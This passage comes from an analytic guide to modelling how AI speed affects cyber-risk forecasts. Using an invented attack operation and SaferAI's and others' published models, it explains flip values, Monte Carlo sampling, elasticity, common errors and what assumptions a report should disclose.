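| Speed | 10 times | 2 to 100 times | 472 to 80 hours | 8.3 times |
| Fixed delays | 72 hours | 24 to 240 hours | 104 to 320 hours | 88 hours |
| Rework factor | 2 | 1 to 5 | 112 to 272 hours | 2.4 |

Delays use up 72 of the 168 hours, which leaves the agent 96 hours to do work that would take a person 800 hours. It therefore has to work at least 8.3 times as fast as a person, which is the flip value for speed.

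Speed affects the total time more than the other inputs do, but mostly at the lower end of its range. At 50 times human speed the operation takes 88 hours, and any further speed saves at most 16 hours. Two forecasters who disagree about whether agents are 5 or 10 times as fast as people would therefore reach opposite conclusions about this operation, but raising an estimate from 50 to 10,000 would not change the conclusion. The conclusion also depends on how long defenders take to respond. If they needed less than 80 hours or more than 472, no speed between 2 and 100 times human speed would change it, with the other inputs at their central values.

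Varying inputs one at a time doesn't show how they interact. At 100 times human speed, raising the rework factor from 1 to 5 adds 16 hours, but at twice human speed it adds 800 hours. The last step is therefore to vary all the inputs together using Monte Carlo sampling, in which a computer picks a random value for each input, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times.

The operation beats the response under the central estimates, but in only about 47 per cent of draws when each input is drawn independently and evenly on the ratio scale. Drawing speeds evenly on an ordinary scale instead would raise the figure to 72 per cent, even with no new evidence about AI.

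The modeller can also hold speed at one value and sample only the rework factor and the delays.

| Speed | Share of draws in which the operation beats the response |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 42% |
| 50 times | 79% |
| 100 times | 82% |
| Instant | 85% |

Even an agent that worked instantly would fail in 15 per cent of draws, because in those draws the delays alone last longer than 168 hours.

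### Elasticity

Elasticity measures how strongly a result responds to a small change in one input. It is the percentage change in the result for a 1 per cent change in the input. For the project speed-up in Amdahl's law, where AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, the elasticity with respect to s is

E = (p/s) / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The elasticity of project speed with respect to AI speed is the share of total project time that the accelerated work still takes. If a project takes humans 100 days and AI does 80 per cent of that work 10 times as fast, the accelerated work takes eight days and the whole project takes 28. The elasticity is 8/28, or about 0.29, so a 1 per cent gain in AI speed makes the project about 0.29 per cent faster. At 100 times human speed, the elasticity is 0.8/20.8, or about 0.04. Doubling AI speed from 10 to 20 times human speed makes the project 17 per cent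 faster, but doubling it from 100 to 200 times makes the project only 2 per cent faster.

Elasticity doesn't reflect how uncertain an input is. In the invented operation, a 1 per cent increase in speed cuts the total time by about 0.53 per cent, and a 1 per cent cut in delays reduces it by 0.47 per cent. Speed is more uncertain, though, because it could plausibly be anywhere in a 50-fold range, compared with a tenfold range for the delays. Better evidence about speed would therefore narrow the estimate more.

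### Common errors

Modellers often vary speed, cost, quality and the number of copies as if they were unrelated. For the thousand hypothetical chips in AI 2027's compute forecast, sampling these independently could pair the slow arrangement's 440,000 copies with the fast arrangement's 1,350 tokens a second. The combined output would be 30 times the most those chips can produce. It is safer to fix the hardware or the budget and work out which combinations it allows.

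Quality can also fall as speed rises. The criminals in the example could double the agent's speed, to 20 times a person's, by switching to a smaller model. But if that model had a rework factor of 5, the operation would take 172 hours and they would miss the deadline.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that some simpler models of cyber risk treat variables as independent or only weakly correlated. It describes Bayesian networks as an alternative. These are diagrams of causes and effects in which the probability of each event can depend on what happened earlier, such as whether the previous stage of an attack succeeded.

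A modeller can also easily count copies twice. For example, the 33-fold speed-up of the Bun port already includes the work of up to 64 copies, so giving each of 64 agents a 33-fold speed-up would count the copies in both the speed and the headcount.

Using a raw time ratio where the scenario requires a net one can reverse the conclusion. GPT-5's ratios on GDPval are 90 raw and 1.39 net. If each were used in place of both speed and rework in the invented operation, the total would be 76 hours with the raw ratio and 360 with the net one. The opposite mistake is to apply a rework factor to a net ratio, which counts the agent's failures twice.

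Reporting only a forecast's median can leave out speeds that would change the conclusion. If Jacob Steinhardt's forecast for 2030 described time ratios, the operation would take 232 hours at his median of five times human speed and fail. But he also gives a one-in-four chance of more than 20 times human speed, at which the operation would take less than 112 hours and succeed.

Finally, in many threat models, attackers have new AI systems while defenders still work at human speed. If AI halved the defenders' response time to 84 hours, the attackers' flip value would rise from 8.3 to 67. If it cut the response time to 72 hours or less, no attacker speed would be enough. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, calls for regular updates to threat models, partly to reflect changes in the balance between attackers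 and defenders. These updates could favour either side, since defenders may have AI tools but lack the authority or staff to act on what the tools find.

### Where speed enters SaferAI's models

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has published numerical models of nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*). Each model multiplies four factors to get the expected damage per year: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

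The worked example is about criminal groups of around ten people that hold small and medium-sized companies to ransom. Without AI, the most likely values are ten groups, each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4 per cent chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per successful attempt. Multiplied together, these give about $102 million in damage a year.

Speed affects the number of attempts, although none of the four factors is itself a speed. Murray and colleagues assume that half of all attempts fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days, and the remaining quarter take ten days and may succeed. The average is 4.25 days, which they round up to five, so six people working on attacks could make six attempts a week. The researchers halve that because a small group would struggle to manage so many, which gives about 150 a year. A separate calculation from past attacks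 gives 350, and they settle on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

To estimate what AI adds, the researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts, for the ransomware example only, how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve certain test problems. For all nine kinds of attack, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five fictional experts. The table gives the simulated experts' estimates for the ransomware example with the best AI of October 2025.

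| Factor | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 12 | 3.7 to 58 | 16 |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 | 71 to 588 | 8 |
| Chance of success | 1.6% | 0.44% to 15% | 34 |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.7 million | $0.28 million to $1.8 million | 7 |

Because the model multiplies its factors, the last column also serves as a one-at-a-time sensitivity test. Varying the number of attempts can change the expected damage eightfold, while varying the chance of success can change it 34-fold. Murray and colleagues used a more formal measure and found that all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty. The ranking in this table may therefore depend on the method, but the number of attempts isn't the dominant factor under either one.

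They also worked out how much each factor contributed to AI's effect. The number of attempts was not the largest contributor in any of the nine models. This conclusion is at least indirectly about speed, and we can look for a value at which it would change.

With a future AI that could solve all the test problems, the most likely number of ransomware groups rises by 77 per cent, from 10 to 17.7, while attempts per group rise by only 25 per cent, from 200 to 250. Attempts per group would have to exceed 354 a year to contribute more than the number of groups. The simulated experts' range for attempts per group runs from 72 to 712, so that part of the ranking could easily reverse. The human experts might have reversed it, because the simulated experts' estimates for factors of this kind were up to 70 per cent lower than theirs.

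If AI cut the work per attempt from five days to half a day, the researchers' own figures for working time would imply 1,560 attempts a year instead of about 150. The simulated experts expected far fewer. They argued that more attempts would make a group more likely to be detected and require more infrastructure, and that people would still have to check the AI's work.

These are good reasons, but they amount to an unstated assumption about bottlenecks. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up raises output by 25 per cent if it applies to about 22 per cent of the work. If it applied to half the work, attempts would rise to 364 a year and overtake the number of groups. The model has no input for this share, so readers who disagree with the implied value can't test another.

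### The missing clock

The ransomware model also has no variable for response time. It includes the chance of detection in the probability that each step succeeds, so a modeller can't make the defenders twice as fast and recalculate. Some of the data needed to add timing to the model exist. Murray and colleagues cite a finding by the security firm Secureworks that the average time intruders spent in a network fell from 4.5 days in 2022 to less than 24 hours in 2023, probably because they wanted to avoid detection.

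The human experts discussed whether attackers can act before defenders respond when they estimated how often attackers gain higher-level access to a network. One argument was that AI could help attackers by shortening a step that carries a high risk of detection. Another was that speed makes little difference against automated defences. With separate inputs for attack time and response time, the researchers could have worked out how fast those defences would need to be for the attacker's speed to make little difference.

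The list of attack steps may be part of the problem. SaferAI takes its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Anthropic matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to the catalogue's categories, but reports that the catalogue has no entries for an AI system that runs a whole attack or changes course without human involvement. Anthropic believes these behaviours determine how fast and how widely such attackers operate.

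SaferAI's models also leave out any improvement in defences. The researchers justify this by saying that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, and add that the models could include defenders later. The assumption may be right for small companies with few security staff, but it is weaker for a large software company that can search its own code with the same AI before anyone else sees the code.

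Another limitation is that the simulation treats all parameters as independent. It draws all the factors for one sample from the same expert, so a pessimist's high estimates stay together. But the number of attacks doesn't respond to how profitable they are, and the chance of success doesn't fall after a costly year in which companies improve their security. A reader raised both effects in the discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on LessWrong, and a contributor from the project agreed that the independence assumption was limiting.

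SaferAI's approach still makes disagreements much easier to find than a scenario described only in words would. The calculation behind the 200 attempts is public, so anyone can redo it assuming ten times the speed. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and the wide ranges support that advice.

Other researchers have measured something closer to speed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which Rodriguez and colleagues identified bottlenecks in cyberattacks, defined as steps that use at least 10 per cent of an attack's resources, and measured how much AI lowered the cost of those steps. SaferAI prefers to estimate the probability that each step succeeds, because it expects probabilities to work for more kinds of risk. For a scenario that depends on timing, the cost of each step is probably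 more useful, since much of that cost is labour.

### Fixed periods in a model of computer worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates how much more damage worms would do if AI helped people write "elite exploits", which take control of widely used software without the user doing anything. Its scenario assumes that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop such an exploit in three months of full-time work.

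That definition contains a flip value. An AI that cut the work from three years to four months would fall short of the threshold despite making the hacker nine times as fast. One that cut the work from four months to ten weeks would meet it with less than a twofold speed-up. A deadline often describes a dangerous capability better than a speed ratio does, because it refers directly to what people can achieve.

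Halstead and Righetti also asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters about giving trusted defenders an unrestricted model four months before everyone else. The typical respondent expected this to reduce the risk, but several doubted that four months would be enough.

Evidence in SaferAI's report suggests that, for devices that are patched late, the defenders' speed matters far more than the attackers'. Criminals often have a working exploit within a week of a patch's release, while about 10 per cent of devices may still lack the patch after four months. Those devices are therefore open to attack for at least 16 weeks. If AI cut the time to write the exploit from a week to a day, the exposure would last only about 5 per cent longer. If defenders installed the patch in half the time, the exposure would fall by more than half.

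### What to disclose

A report that relies on a speed assumption should give readers enough information to replace it with their own. For the invented operation, this information would fit in a short table.

| What to disclose | Invented operation |
|---|---|
| Type of speed | Raw time ratio for one agent |
| Value and range | 10 times, from 2 to 100 |
| Source of the value | Invented; a real report would name the model, date, speed setting and timed tasks |
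| Human baseline | 400 working hours for skilled people who don't know the target network, without AI |
| Failures, checking and repair | Rework factor of 2, from 1 to 5, not included in the speed |
| Copies | One agent |
| Delays that AI doesn't shorten | 72 hours, from 24 to 240 |
| Response time | 168 hours from the first detectable action, for defenders without AI |
| Flip value for speed | 8.3 times |
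| Result with all inputs varied | The operation beats the response in 47% of draws, if the inputs are independent |

A reader who doubts the central estimate can compare their own estimate with the flip value of 8.3. If they think agents are only five times as fast as people, they can reject the conclusion without rebuilding the model.
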